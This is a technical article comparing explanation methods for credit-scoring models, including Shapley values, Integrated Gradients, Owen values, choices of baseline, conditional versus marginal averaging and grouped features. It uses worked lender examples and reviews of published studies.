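Under Baseline Shapley, if the first card switches first, it raises the score by 3 and the second card then adds nothing. If the second card switches first, it raises the score by 2 and the first card then adds 1. Averaging over the two orders attributes 2 to the first card and 1 to the second. Integrated Gradients follows the diagonal, where the applicant's record at t is (3t, 2t). The first number is always the larger, so the score has a slope of 1 with respect to the first card and 0 with respect to the second. Integrated Gradients therefore attributes 3 to the first card and 0 to the second.

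For these corners, m = 3t₁ + 2t₂ − 2t₁t₂. Halfway along the diagonal, m is 2.0, while the model's output is the larger of 1.5 and 1, which is 1.5. The model has a crease where the two cards are equal, and the blend smooths it away. Along the diagonal, the second card has some influence on the blend but none on the real model.

Feng and colleagues also discuss the maximum, because neural networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, build their outputs from creases of this kind. Their printed formula gives the first feature an attribution of x₁ whenever x₁ + x₂ is positive. For the applicant above, the first card would get 3 and the second, by symmetry, would get 2, which adds up to 5 although the score is only 3. With a zero baseline, the condition should be that x₁ is greater than x₂.

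The corrected formula reveals a practical weakness in Integrated Gradients, which can give two nearly identical applicants opposite explanations. It attributes everything to the first card for an applicant at (3.00, 2.99) and everything to the second for one at (2.99, 3.00). Baseline Shapley attributes about 1.5 to each card for both applicants. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Distributing Synergy Functions* that Integrated Gradients is undefined for an exact tie, because the whole path lies along the crease, where the gradient does not exist.

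Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a model that returns the smaller of two features, with a baseline of zero for both and an applicant at (5, 1). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the second feature, which limits the score. They report Baseline Shapley attributions of 2.5 and −1.5, but this appears to be a mistake. Changing either feature alone leaves the minimum at 0, so whichever feature changes second gets the full credit of 1, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.5.

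An average over paths can't give a negative attribution in that example, because the minimum never falls as either feature rises. So the two methods can disagree about a feature's sign only where the model's response to that feature changes direction, as the response to utilization did in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation. If a lender constrains its model so that more late payments never improve an applicant's score, the methods can't disagree about the sign for late payments.

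Shapley values and Integrated Gradients differ only when the model's bend in one feature between the corners depends on another feature. An additive model can have sharply curved parts, and its blend replaces each of them with a straight line. But each curve meets its line at both ends, so the differences in slope add up to zero along the path and the two methods agree.

### How each method divides an interaction

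The simplest smooth case where the two methods disagree is x₁x₂². With a baseline of zero, the product stays at zero until both features have switched from the baseline to their actual values. Baseline Shapley therefore gives the whole product to whichever feature switches second, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature half. For Integrated Gradients, the slope with respect to x₁ at point t on the path is t²x₂². Multiplying by x₁ and integrating over t from 0 to 1 gives x₁ one third of the total. The slope with respect to x₂ is 2t²x₁x₂, which gives x₂ the other two thirds.

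Feng and colleagues derive the attributions for any baseline. Subtracting one of their formulas from the other shows how much credit the two methods place differently:

(Baseline Shapley for x₁) − (Integrated Gradients for x₁) = (coefficient) × (change in x₁) × (change in x₂)² / 6

Suppose the invented lender's interaction term used the square of utilization, 0.5 × (late payments) × (utilization)². The formula gives 0.5 × 2 × 0.7² / 6, or about 0.08.

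| Share of the interaction | Baseline Shapley | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 0.425 | 0.343 |
| Utilization | 0.385 | 0.467 |
| Total | 0.810 | 0.810 |

The larger share of the interaction moves from one feature to the other, but the applicant's leading reason stays the same, because late payments also contribute 1.00 on their own, against 0.70 for utilization. The formula also shows that the difference shrinks quickly for applicants close to the baseline. Halving both changes would reduce the difference to one eighth of its size.

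Lundstrom and Razaviyayn generalize this by breaking any model down into synergies. A synergy is the part of the output that belongs to a particular set of features and is zero if any of them is at its baseline value. For the two credit cards, the first card alone contributes 3, the second alone contributes 2, and the pair has a synergy of −2, because together they reach only 3. Baseline Shapley divides each synergy equally among its features, so it takes 1 away from each card, which gives the 2 and 1 found above.

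Integrated Gradients divides the credit for a synergy according to its functional form. For a product of powers, each feature's share is proportional to its exponent. In Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's example, x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at the point (2, 2) with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives 100/101 of the total to x₁, while Baseline Shapley gives half to each feature. Both researchers call the equal split unsophisticated and, given the formula, intuitively incorrect.

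This argument is reasonable when the exponents mean something, but in a credit table they may only reflect how someone coded a column. If the lender stored utilization already squared, the invented interaction would become a simple product, and Integrated Gradients would give 0.425 and 0.385, the same as Baseline Shapley, although no applicant's score would change. Choosing between income and its logarithm raises the same problem. Baseline Shapley gives the same answer under any one-to-one recoding of a column, because the model's scores at the corners stay the same, whereas Integrated Gradients is guaranteed to do so only for changes of unit or zero point. A lender defending an Integrated Gradients explanation therefore also has to defend the scale on which it measures each input.

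### How big are the differences in a fitted network?

Feng and colleagues ran two simulations to test whether the two methods differ much in a trained model, which formulas alone cannot show. In each simulation, they drew 10,000 records with independent features spread evenly between −1 and 2, computed an outcome from a known formula, and added random noise. They then trained a ReLU network on the data and compared the two methods for 100 randomly chosen records, with every feature's baseline at the midpoint of 0.5.

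The first formula is additive, with five differently shaped curves:

max(0, x₁) + x₂³ + exp(−2x₃) + 1/(1 + |x₄|) + √|x₅|

The methods agree exactly on this formula, so any difference must come from the network's imperfect approximation of it. The methods differed on all five features, by about the same amount for the first three, less for x₅ and much less for x₄. Feng and colleagues judged these differences not substantial.

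The second formula includes several kinds of interaction:

x₁ + … + x₈ + x₁x₂ + 0.5x₃x₄² + 2 max(x₅, x₆) + 1.5|x₇ + x₈|

Here the methods differ even on the formula for every feature except x₁ and x₂. Training a network introduced a difference for x₁. For the other features, the differences in the network were not much larger than those in the formula. Feng and colleagues concluded that the differences are "not excessively big" and that one can choose between the methods by convenience.

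It is hard to know how far to trust that conclusion, because the results appear only as histograms of raw differences, with no count of how often the top feature changed, which is what a declined applicant would notice. The sizes of the differences also depend heavily on the chosen formula. For 0.5x₃x₄², the difference for x₃ can't exceed 0.28 anywhere in the simulated range and averages about 0.05, while x₃'s own linear term averages 0.75. The term that takes the maximum of x₅ and x₆ can produce a much larger difference. For a record with x₅ at 2.00 and x₆ at 1.99, Integrated Gradients gives them 4.5 and 1.5 in total, while Baseline Shapley gives them about 3.0 each, a difference of about 1.5 for each feature.

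Independent features also make the task easier than it would be for a lender. The simulated records fill the whole box, so the network was trained on examples near every corner. With correlated credit data, some corners are the rare feature combinations that Nair and colleagues warned about. Baseline Shapley would use the network's output at those corners, while the Integrated Gradients path might never pass near them.

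### Removing the interactions by splitting the data

Since interactions between features make the methods disagree, one response is to look for groups of borrowers for whom the model has few interactions. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance. Partial dependence averages the model's output over the data with one feature held fixed. Permutation importance replaces one feature's values with values from other records and measures how much the output changes. The paper shows that partial dependence ignores a feature's interactions, SHAP counts an equal share of each, and permutation importance counts each in full, so all three agree when there are no interactions.

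They then grew decision trees that split the records into regions where the model is as close to additive as possible. They tested these trees on random forests and boosted trees for six datasets, including one covering 30,000 credit card clients of a Taiwanese bank. Any split tends to reduce disagreement, because predictions vary less within a smaller region and all the attributions shrink. So they compared their trees with random splits and with ordinary trees fitted to the model's predictions. Their trees reduced disagreement more than either.

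On the Taiwanese data, every tree first split clients by whether they had a payment delay in September. In the boosted model, an August delay raised the predicted risk for clients without a September delay and lowered it for those with one. A single average over all clients would hide these opposite effects. Laberge and colleagues admit that they can't fully explain the model's behavior in every region.

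Laberge and colleagues did not test Integrated Gradients, but the same reasoning applies to it. Their regions are boxes, so if the baseline and the applicant are in the same one, all the corners and the whole diagonal are too. If the model is also additive and smooth there, Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients must agree. But a typical approved borrower will often be in a different region from a declined applicant. With a baseline from the applicant's own region, both clients would have had a September delay, so the delay would get zero attribution. The methods would agree, but they would no longer compare the applicant with a typical approved borrower. Laberge and colleagues mention another drawback: users have to understand a separate explanation for each region.

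### Tree ensembles have no slope to follow

Integrated Gradients gives no usable answer for many credit models. A decision tree's output jumps where a feature crosses one of the tree's cutoffs and is flat everywhere else, so its slope is undefined at the jumps and zero elsewhere. If a tree adds 1.0 to the log-odds of anyone with a late payment, Integrated Gradients will generally find a slope of zero at every point it samples and attribute nothing to any feature, even though the score has risen by 1.0. Sums of many trees have the same problem. So does a classical scorecard if the explanation starts from the raw fields, because the scorecard divides each field into ranges and the score changes in steps between them.

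Merrill and colleagues, who worked at the lending technology company ZestFinance, explain that smoothing the steps falls short as a repair because different ways of smoothing can divide the credit differently among several features. With only one feature, every way of smoothing a step gives the same total.

Generalized Integrated Gradients, from Merrill and colleagues, keeps the straight line from baseline to applicant and treats the jumps separately. Wherever the line crosses a feature's cutoff, that feature gets the whole jump. If the line crosses cutoffs for two or more features at the same point, the method divides the jump among them with Shapley weights. Between jumps it adds up slopes as Integrated Gradients does, so it can also explain a model that combines trees with a neural network. Merrill and colleagues prove that it is the only method that satisfies all their axioms. One axiom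 requires the attributions to depend only on how the model behaves close to the line. Baseline Shapley can't meet this condition because it evaluates the model at corners far from the line.

Feng and colleagues briefly dismiss the method as "not particularly novel" because, in their view, it just uses Baseline Shapley at the jumps. Since so many lenders use trees, they recommend Baseline Shapley for general use. Merrill and colleagues had already conceded that the weights are Shapley's, but replied that the weights rarely matter. In their studies, no more than a few crossings in a thousand involved more than one feature. At all the others, a single feature is assigned the whole jump.

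The reply is right that the two methods differ, but the difference does not always favor the newer one. For example, suppose a tree adds 1.0 to the log-odds if an applicant has at least one late payment and utilization above 0.5. The baseline is again no late payments and utilization of 0.20, and the applicant's utilization is 0.90, so the straight line from the baseline to the applicant crosses the utilization cutoff at t = 0.43. The score jumps only once the line has crossed both cutoffs, so the feature whose cutoff is crossed later receives all of the attribution.

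| Late payments | Tree's cutoff for late payments | Line crosses it at | Generalized Integrated Gradients (late payments, utilization) | Baseline Shapley (late payments, utilization) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | t = 0.50 | 1.0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | t = 0.33 | 0, 1.0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | t = 0.25 | 0, 1.0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

With a third late payment, the share of the attribution given to late payments falls from 100% to zero. The last row is more troubling because two trees that always give the same score produce opposite explanations. Late payments come in whole numbers, so cutoffs of 0.5 and 1 sort every possible borrower the same way.

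In an ensemble of several hundred trees with cutoffs in many places, some of these reversals would cancel out. Merrill and colleagues' experiments can't show how many would remain in a lender's model, because they used two simulated datasets and the forest data, not credit records. Baseline Shapley avoids the problem because it never evaluates the tree at intermediate values such as half a late payment. That is a stronger reason to prefer it for tree ensembles than its rival's lack of novelty.

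## How much depends on the baseline and on how absent features are filled in?

The comparisons so far used different methods with the same baseline. Changing the baseline can alter an explanation as much as changing the method.

In the three-feature case, the applicant had a value of 2 for each of late payments, amount overdue and credit score, and the baseline had 0 for all three. The lender could instead set the baseline credit score to 1, or to 2, the applicant's own score.

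| Baseline | Baseline Shapley | Integrated Gradients | Owen value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.67, 0.67, −0.33 | 1.00, 1.00, −1.00 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.58, 0.58, −0.17 | 0.67, 0.67, −0.33 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 |
| (0, 0, 2) | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 |

With a baseline score of 1, Integrated Gradients gives the same attributions as Baseline Shapley with a baseline score of 0. Someone who saw only the attributions couldn't tell whether the lender had changed its method or its baseline. Comparing the totals wouldn't help either, because all three baseline borrowers have a default probability below 0.0001, so every set of attributions adds up to about 1.

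Integrated Gradients again keeps the proportions of the log-odds contributions. From the baseline (0, 0, 1), each past-due feature adds 20 to the log-odds and the credit score subtracts 10, a net rise of 30, so the shares are 20/30, 20/30 and −10/30. Baseline Shapley depends on the probability of default when only one past-due feature has switched from its baseline value. Default was almost certain at that point when the baseline credit score was 0, but with a baseline score of 1 the log-odds are 0 and the probability is one half. Switching the credit score next therefore lowers the probability by only 0.5, and the credit score's attribution halves.

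The Owen value does not change because the credit score switches only when both past-due features are off or both are on, and at those points a score anywhere from 0 to 2 makes almost no difference. This is a coincidence. With a baseline of (1, 0, 0), the Owen values change to 0.25, 0.50 and −0.25.

### Five baselines for one applicant

All three methods give the same attributions for the log-odds of the invented lender's first model, so any variation in the table below comes from the baseline alone. The applicant is the same as before, with two late payments, utilization of 0.90, a monthly income of $3,000 and an age of 30.

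| Baseline (late payments, utilization, income, age) | Late payments | Utilization | Income | Age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 1.00 | 0.90 | −0.30 | −0.30 | 1.30 |
| Average applicant (0.4, 0.50, $5,000, 40) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.50 |
| Typical approved borrower (0, 0.20, $6,000, 45) | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 2.15 |
| Best values on file (0, 0, $20,000, 75) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.70 | 0.45 | 4.05 |
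| Nearby approved record (2, 0.80, $3,000, 30) | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

The main reason for her high score is late payments in three rows, income in one and utilization in another.

**All zeros.** This baseline compares her with a borrower whose features are all zero. Sarpong and Commey list it among the common choices, and Chen, Chen and Ye used it on Give Me Some Credit for simplicity. But zero means something different in each column. Zero late payments is a good record, zero income is a very bad one, and no borrower has an age of zero. Her low income therefore counts in her favor, because it is above zero.

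With the average applicant as the baseline, attributions explain what sets an applicant apart from everyone who applies. The average applicant might not get a loan either. Modarres, Louie and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending*, trained a neural network on HELOC, FICO's public dataset of applications for home equity credit lines. The network gave the average applicant a 59 percent probability of being a bad risk and an applicant with no credit history almost 100 percent. If the applicant with no history is the baseline, no one's probability can be meaningfully higher, so by completeness the attributions for a rejected applicant would add up to zero or less, and the explanation of the refusal would, on balance, consist of points in the applicant's favor.

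Comparing the applicant with an approved borrower is closer to what a declined applicant wants to know, but approved borrowers vary widely. According to Nair and colleagues, lenders commonly choose a reference point with the maximum or near-maximum predictor values in the approved region. In the table, using the best values on file as the baseline makes income the main reason, mostly because someone on file earns $20,000 a month. Nair and colleagues consider a percentile such as the median more reasonable.

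Using the nearest approved record as the baseline shows the smallest change that would have been enough for approval. If the applicant could change only her utilization, lowering it to 0.80 would bring her probability of default to 19.8 percent, just under the cutoff. The explanation then leaves out her two late payments. Nair and colleagues call this the most favorable reference from the applicant's point of view, but they point out that the lender estimates the boundary between approval and refusal from data, so its position is uncertain. They add that the lender may find it hard to explain its choices to several customers, because every applicant gets a different baseline.

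A lender can also match the baseline to the applicant on some features and not others. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest this for declined loans, where an explanation is more useful if it credits only features the applicant can change. If the typical approved borrower were also 30, age would get an attribution of zero and the total would fall to 2.00. This would hide the model's use of age, so a lender checking for age effects would need a baseline with a different age from the applicant's.

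Modarres and colleagues also tested how much the choice of baseline affects Integrated Gradients. They drew baselines at random from the range of each column, then from records on the network's decision boundary, and then from the ten boundary records closest to each applicant. Varying the baseline could change an explanation as much as the applicant's own profile did. Restricting the baselines to the boundary cut the standard deviation of the attributions from 0.002 to 0.001. They treated this as a gain in reliability, but a narrower range of baselines will usually give more consistent attributions even if the baselines are poorly chosen.

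### How often does the main reason change?

Sudjianto and Burakov provide the best count. In each of five simulated datasets, they used Baseline Shapley to explain 400 declined applications, treating related fields as single units. They compared each applicant with 50 records that had narrowly passed. They chose these records in two ways, either at random from everyone within 0.3 log-odds of the cutoff, or by taking the records in that band that the model's trees most often sorted into the same final branches as the applicant.

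Switching the comparison records from random borderline borrowers to similar ones changed the main reason for 32 percent of applicants. Refitting the model with a different tree-building library changed it for only 3 to 6 percent, and replacing the fitted model with the true formula for default, which removes the model's errors, changed it for about 7 percent.

The applicant with a recent serious delinquency, mentioned earlier, shows why. She was using 53 percent of her credit limit, the same as the average for the randomly drawn records, so revolving credit got −0.07 and delinquency got 1.87. The more similar records all had a delinquency and averaged 27 percent, which gave revolving credit 1.14 and delinquency 0.61. The gap being explained was nearly the same in both comparisons, 1.76 and 1.75. Sudjianto and Burakov picked her because the change was unusually large. They did not run this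 comparison on real credit records, so the 32 percent figure is not an estimate for any actual lender.

Regulation B, the US rule on explaining credit refusals, doesn't settle which comparison to use. Sudjianto and Burakov note that its official interpretations describe comparing the applicant either with people at or slightly above the passing score or with all applicants.

### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

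A single baseline borrower is always somewhat arbitrary, so many tools fill in absent features from a whole dataset. There are two main ways to do this, and they define the value of a coalition S differently:

marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Here x_S is the applicant's values for the features in S, X is a random record from the data, X_rest is that record's values for the other features, and E is an average. Suppose S contains only late payments, and the applicant has two. For the marginal version, we set late payments to 2 in every record, run the model on each and average the outputs. For the conditional version, we average the model's outputs over only the records that already have two late payments.

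Marginal Shapley values are the average of Baseline Shapley values when each record is used in turn as the baseline. Integrated Gradients can be averaged over many baselines in the same way. For a model that is a weighted sum, both averages give each feature its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the mean.

The marginal and conditional versions agree if the features are independent, but features in credit data are not. People with two late payments tend to use more of their credit limits than average. Under the conditional version, learning about the late payments therefore raises the expected score partly because it makes high utilization more likely, even before utilization is known. The late payments are then credited with part of utilization's effect.

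Sundararajan and Najmi take this to its limit with a model that uses one feature, y, and ignores another, x. The output is y².

| Share of the data | x | y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| About half | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| About half | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The applicant is the rare record (5, 5), with an output of 25. The average output is about 2.5, which leaves 22.5 to divide between the two features. No other record has x = 5, so under the conditional version, knowing x alone raises the expected output from 2.5 to 25, and so does knowing y alone. Whichever feature comes first gets the whole 22.5, so each one averages 11.25, and a feature that the model never uses gets half the credit.

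Under the marginal version, overwriting x with 5 in every record doesn't change the output, which depends only on y. So x gets 0 and y gets 22.5.

The conditional version can also reverse a feature's direction. Sundararajan and Najmi's example is the function 100x + y, with three equally common records, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). We can read x as a previous default that adds 100 points to a risk score, and y as a late payment that adds 1. For an applicant with a previous default and no late payment, the conditional attribution to the late-payment field is +16.1. If she also has a late payment, it becomes −7.9, even though her risk score is higher. This happens because everyone in this small dataset without a late payment has a previous default, so having no late payment indicates a default, which adds far more to the score. The marginal attributions are −0.67 and +0.33 respectively, which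 match the direction of the field's effect on the score.

The effect can be large in more realistic data. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, installment debt initially had a direct effect on default. Its average conditional Shapley value, calculated from the true default probabilities, was 0.129 for a sample of declined applicants. When they removed installment debt from the default formula, the average fell only to 0.116, because installment debt was still correlated with other signs of financial stress.

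### Estimating what the data leave out

The conditional version also has a practical problem, because few borrowers share an exact income and almost none share an exact income, utilization and debt ratio. If each of the applicant's values is unique in the data, knowing any one feature leaves only her own record, so every feature gets an equal share regardless of the model.

Software therefore has to estimate the conditional averages, for example by including records that are close to the applicant's. Sundararajan and Najmi tried this on a diabetes dataset, counting values as close if they were within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations. The two settings gave different attributions, and it was unclear which was better. Seven of the ten features in their linear model had a weight of zero, but the conditional version still gave them nonzero attributions.

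Marginal values are easier to compute, but they depend on model outputs for records that may not exist, like the impossible borrowers discussed earlier. The software can also fill in all the absent features from the same record or draw each one separately. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this choice can change even the sum of the attributions. Suppose a model multiplies two yes-or-no features that always match in the data and equal 1 in half the records. For an applicant with both at 1, the attributions add up to 0.50 if the software draws both features from the same record, but 0.75 if it draws them separately.

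The result also depends on whether we average log-odds or probabilities. If the possible records have log-odds of 0 and 4, averaging the log-odds gives 2, while averaging the probabilities and converting back to log-odds gives 1.05. In Sudjianto and Burakov's terms, only the second figure measures what we learn about default from the known features.

### The causal argument for marginal values

The 2017 paper that introduced SHAP defined it with conditional averages, then used marginal ones as an easier approximation. Other researchers tried to improve the approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that these efforts were misguided because the marginal version was already correct.

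The argument for the marginal formula separates a fact about a person from the number entered into a model. A person's late payments and utilization may share a cause, such as losing a job, but the model's output depends only on the numbers entered. To find out what the late-payment input does, we should change that number and leave the others alone. Changing it gives us no new information about the person's utilization, so there is no reason to restrict the other inputs to values that usually go with two late payments. In causal inference, changing an input this way is an intervention rather than an observation, and it leads to the marginal formula.

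The argument assumes only that a model's inputs cause its output, which is hard to dispute. It doesn't require knowing what causes default, but this also limits what it can show. Marginal values, like other attributions, don't show what would happen if the applicant made a change in her life, such as paying off a credit card.

Janzing and colleagues also tested linear models on simulated data with three and ten features and on a real dataset of smartphone sensor readings. They took the correct attribution to be the feature's weight times its distance from the mean, and the marginal version came much closer to this than the conditional version. These experiments add little to the argument, because the marginal version computes exactly that formula for a linear model, and anyone who preferred conditional values would reject the formula as the standard.

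Janzing and colleagues are more persuasive in answering Sundararajan and Najmi's objection that averaging over data can give different attributions to features with the same value and the same effect on the score. Suppose a score simply adds late payments on cards to late payments on loans, and an applicant has two of each. If the averages are 1.5 for cards and 1.1 for loans, the attributions are 0.5 and 0.9. Janzing and colleagues reply that this is sensible because her loan record is further from the average. Which view is right depends on whether she wants to know how the score treats late payments or why her score is unusual.

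### True to the model or true to the data?

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. Marginal values suit someone who wants to understand a particular model, while conditional values suit someone who wants to use the model to learn about the world.

In a simple example from their paper, the model is x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, every feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the record to explain is (1, 1, 1). The marginal values are 1, 2 and 3, whatever the correlations between features. If the features follow a normal distribution and only x₂ and x₃ are correlated, with a correlation of 0.8, the conditional values are 1, 2.4 and 2.6, which brings the two correlated features closer to equal shares.

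Their example of being true to the model is a loan decision. They trained a logistic regression to predict default on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by marginal or conditional Shapley value. To simulate an applicant acting on the explanation, they set the top-ranked feature to its mean, then the next, up to ten features, and recorded the predicted log-odds of default after each step. The log-odds fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking than when they followed the conditional one. They show this in a graph, with a wide spread across applicants, but give no figure for the average difference.

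The result was nearly guaranteed, because in a logistic regression a feature's marginal value in log-odds is exactly the amount by which the log-odds fall when that feature is set to its mean. No other ranking could lower the score faster. Chen, Janizek and colleagues acknowledge this connection, and the experiment does show that conditional values can lead an applicant to work on features that don't affect her score. But it cannot show that setting features to their means is a good measure of what helps her, since she cannot change her age, and changing one part of her finances may change others.

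An experiment with gene activity data from leukemia patients shows a case where conditional values are useful. The drug response was simulated and depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model was a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated set and drop the rest. Conditional values found more of the 40 genes than marginal values did, because they gave credit to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped, which would help a researcher choosing genes to test. However, marginal values did about as well when applied to an elastic net, a similar model that spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

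Conditional values could still help a lender check whether other fields are standing in for a characteristic it must not use. For example, Chen, Janizek and colleagues left body mass index out of a mortality model, but it still received conditional credit because it was correlated with features such as waist circumference. The researchers note that a simple check of correlations would also find such stand-ins. The same property makes conditional values risky as reasons for a refusal, since they could credit a field that played no part in the score.

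### A warning from Bank of England staff

In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino of the Bank's model review team argue that these popular explanation methods assume independent features and become unreliable when that assumption fails. Posts on the blog do not represent the Bank's views.

They generated datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 features each. Some had independent features, while others had mostly weak correlations, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20, which they consider typical of credit-risk data. The outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a boosted tree model and a neural network, and explained each with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance. They repeated this 500 times and compared the resulting feature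 rankings with the ranking of the true weights.

The rank correlation was close to 1 for every method when features were independent. When they were correlated, the median was typically between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative. In many runs, one of the three most important features fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

This is good evidence that such rankings can mislead people about what drives an outcome. It is weaker evidence that they misdescribe the model, because Cickovic and Serafino compared the rankings with the weights that generated the data, not with what each model had learned. When two features are correlated, a model can predict well while relying on the wrong one, and their test would mark an explanation wrong for correctly showing this. In Chen, Janizek and colleagues' terms, the test measures whether explanations are true to the data, while a declined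 applicant mostly needs one that is true to the model. The rankings also cover whole datasets, so they don't show how often an individual applicant would get the wrong main reason.

Cickovic and Serafino doubt that conditional values are a practical remedy, because estimating how dozens of features vary together is slow and fragile. They suggest sorting correlated features into meaningful groups, such as credit behavior or socioeconomic status, and explaining the model in terms of those groups.

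## Why does grouping related features change the result?

Cickovic and Serafino advise explaining a model in terms of groups but don't specify how to calculate a group's attribution. A lender can calculate an attribution for each feature and add them up within each group, or it can treat each group as a single player, which gives the group Shapley value. In the three-feature case, the attributions to late payments and the overdue amount add up to 1.33 under Baseline Shapley and 2.00 under Integrated Gradients. The group Shapley value, which the Owen value divides between the two features, is 1.00.

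Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, see no reason to prefer the sum of the Shapley values of a group's features. They point out, correctly, that the sum takes longer to compute. They also object that it generally isn't the group's Shapley value in a game where the groups are the players, but this assumes that groups are the right players, which a lender has to decide.

### When every method gives the same total

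Suppose a model is additive across groups, meaning that it is a sum of parts and each part uses the features of only one group:

f(x) = f₁(features in group 1) + … + fₗ(features in group l)

When the model is a sum of parts, with part fₖ using only the features in group k, those features can interact in any way. By linearity, we can attribute each part separately and add the results. By the dummy axiom, features outside group k get zero attribution from fₖ, because fₖ doesn't use them. By completeness, the attributions within group k must then add up to fₖ(applicant) − fₖ(baseline). Any method that satisfies these three axioms gives the group this total. The group Shapley value is the same, because switching group k from its baseline values to the applicant's changes the output by that amount, whatever values the other groups' features take.

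The three-feature model is additive across groups in log-odds, where every method gives +40 to the past-due group and −20 to the credit score. It is not additive in probability, where the group totals differ between methods. Group totals can therefore differ only through interactions between groups. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (Zheng, Deng and Zhang, 2025) also traces such conflicts to interactions.

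For conditional Shapley values, the result also requires the groups to be statistically independent. Jullum and colleagues prove this version, as does *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (2021), by Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues at the lender Discover Financial Services.

Miroshnikov and colleagues also give an example without additivity. In credit terms, a model multiplies late payments by utilization, each measured from its average, and ignores a third column that belongs to the late-payment group. If that column is a perfect copy of late payments, the conditional Shapley values of the group's features sum to only a third of the product. The group Shapley value is half the product, with or without the copy. When groups are independent, the marginal and conditional group Shapley values are also equal, so the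 lender doesn't have to choose between them.

### How an interaction between groups gets divided

*Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (Kępczyński and Skibski, 2025) works out how much of each synergy a group receives. If a synergy involves t features and q of them belong to the group, summing the features' Shapley values gives the group q/t of the synergy, while merging the group into one player gives it 1/(t − q + 1).

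| Features in the synergy | Summed Baseline Shapley | Merged group |
|---|---|---|
| One from the group, one from outside | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two from the group, one from outside | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Three from the group, one from outside | 3/4 | 1/2 |

If the lender adds up the values of a group's columns, the group's share of a synergy grows with the number of its columns that take part. If the lender instead merges all the features into groups and treats each group as one feature, as the group Shapley value does, each group in the synergy gets an equal share.

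In the three-feature case, late payments and the overdue amount each contribute 1 alone. They have a synergy of −1 with each other, and each has a synergy of −1 with the credit score. All three together have a synergy of +2. In the total for the past-due group (late payments and the overdue amount), everything except the +2 cancels out. Summing the two features' Shapley values gives the group two thirds of the +2, or 1.33, while the group Shapley value gives it half, or 1.00.

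An interaction between only two features doesn't make the summed totals differ from the group values, because both approaches divide it in half. Jullum and colleagues' simulations partly confirm this. With ten independent features, adding simple products across groups did not make the two differ. Correlation between groups did, as expected with conditional values. The simulations also showed a large difference for curved interactions between pairs of independent features. That result is hard to reconcile with the theory, and may have occurred because the averages were estimated from random samples.

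Integrated Gradients gives a group the same total whether the lender groups the features first or adds up their attributions afterwards. All the features in a group move together along the straight line from the baseline to the applicant's values, so we can treat the group's progress along that line as one feature. The total can still differ from the group Shapley value, because Integrated Gradients uses the model's gradients along the line, while the group Shapley value uses the model's outputs with each group set entirely to its baseline values or the applicant's. This difference can appear even when each group has only one feature, as with x₁x₂².

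Kępczyński and Skibski find both summing and merging unsatisfactory. Suppose A and B together produce one unit, and C and D together produce another. Both approaches give a total of 1 to the pair A and B and also to the pair A and C, although removing A and B would destroy only one unit and removing A and C would destroy both. Their alternative, the Union Shapley value, gives 1/2 to A and B and 1 to A and C. But it also gives 1/2 to C and D, so the totals for A and B and for C and D add up to only 1 of the 2 units, and a lender that needs completeness can't use it.

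### Four requirements for a group's total

Chen and colleagues defend the group Shapley value with two requirements for credit explanations. An explanation should stay the same if the lender records the same facts differently, and the total attributed to the past-due features should not shrink when the payment record gets worse. They turn these into four axioms and prove which methods always satisfy them.

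| What the axiom requires of a group's total | Summed Baseline Shapley | Summed Integrated Gradients | Group Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change if the lender replaces the group's columns with sums, differences or rescaled versions that carry the same information (group affine scale invariance) | No | Yes | Yes |
| No change if the lender replaces an amount with a ratio (group linear fractional invariance) | No | No | Yes |
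| No fall when a feature that raises the risk increases (group demand individual monotonicity) | No | No | Yes |
| No fall when a unit moves from a less serious feature to a more serious one, as when a debt grows older (group strong pairwise monotonicity) | No | No | Yes |

The group Shapley value passes because it evaluates the model only on records in which each group comes entirely from the applicant or entirely from the baseline. Re-recording a group's facts doesn't change the model's outputs for those records, and worsening the applicant's payment record can only raise the outputs for the records that include it.

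Chen and colleagues recommend the four axioms for groups of features that describe the same characteristic, not for every group. For example, they wouldn't expect a group made up of late payments and income to get a larger total after every extra late payment. Their table also leaves out plain symmetry, which *Dimensions of Power* (2026) proves the Owen value violates.

### Recording the same facts differently

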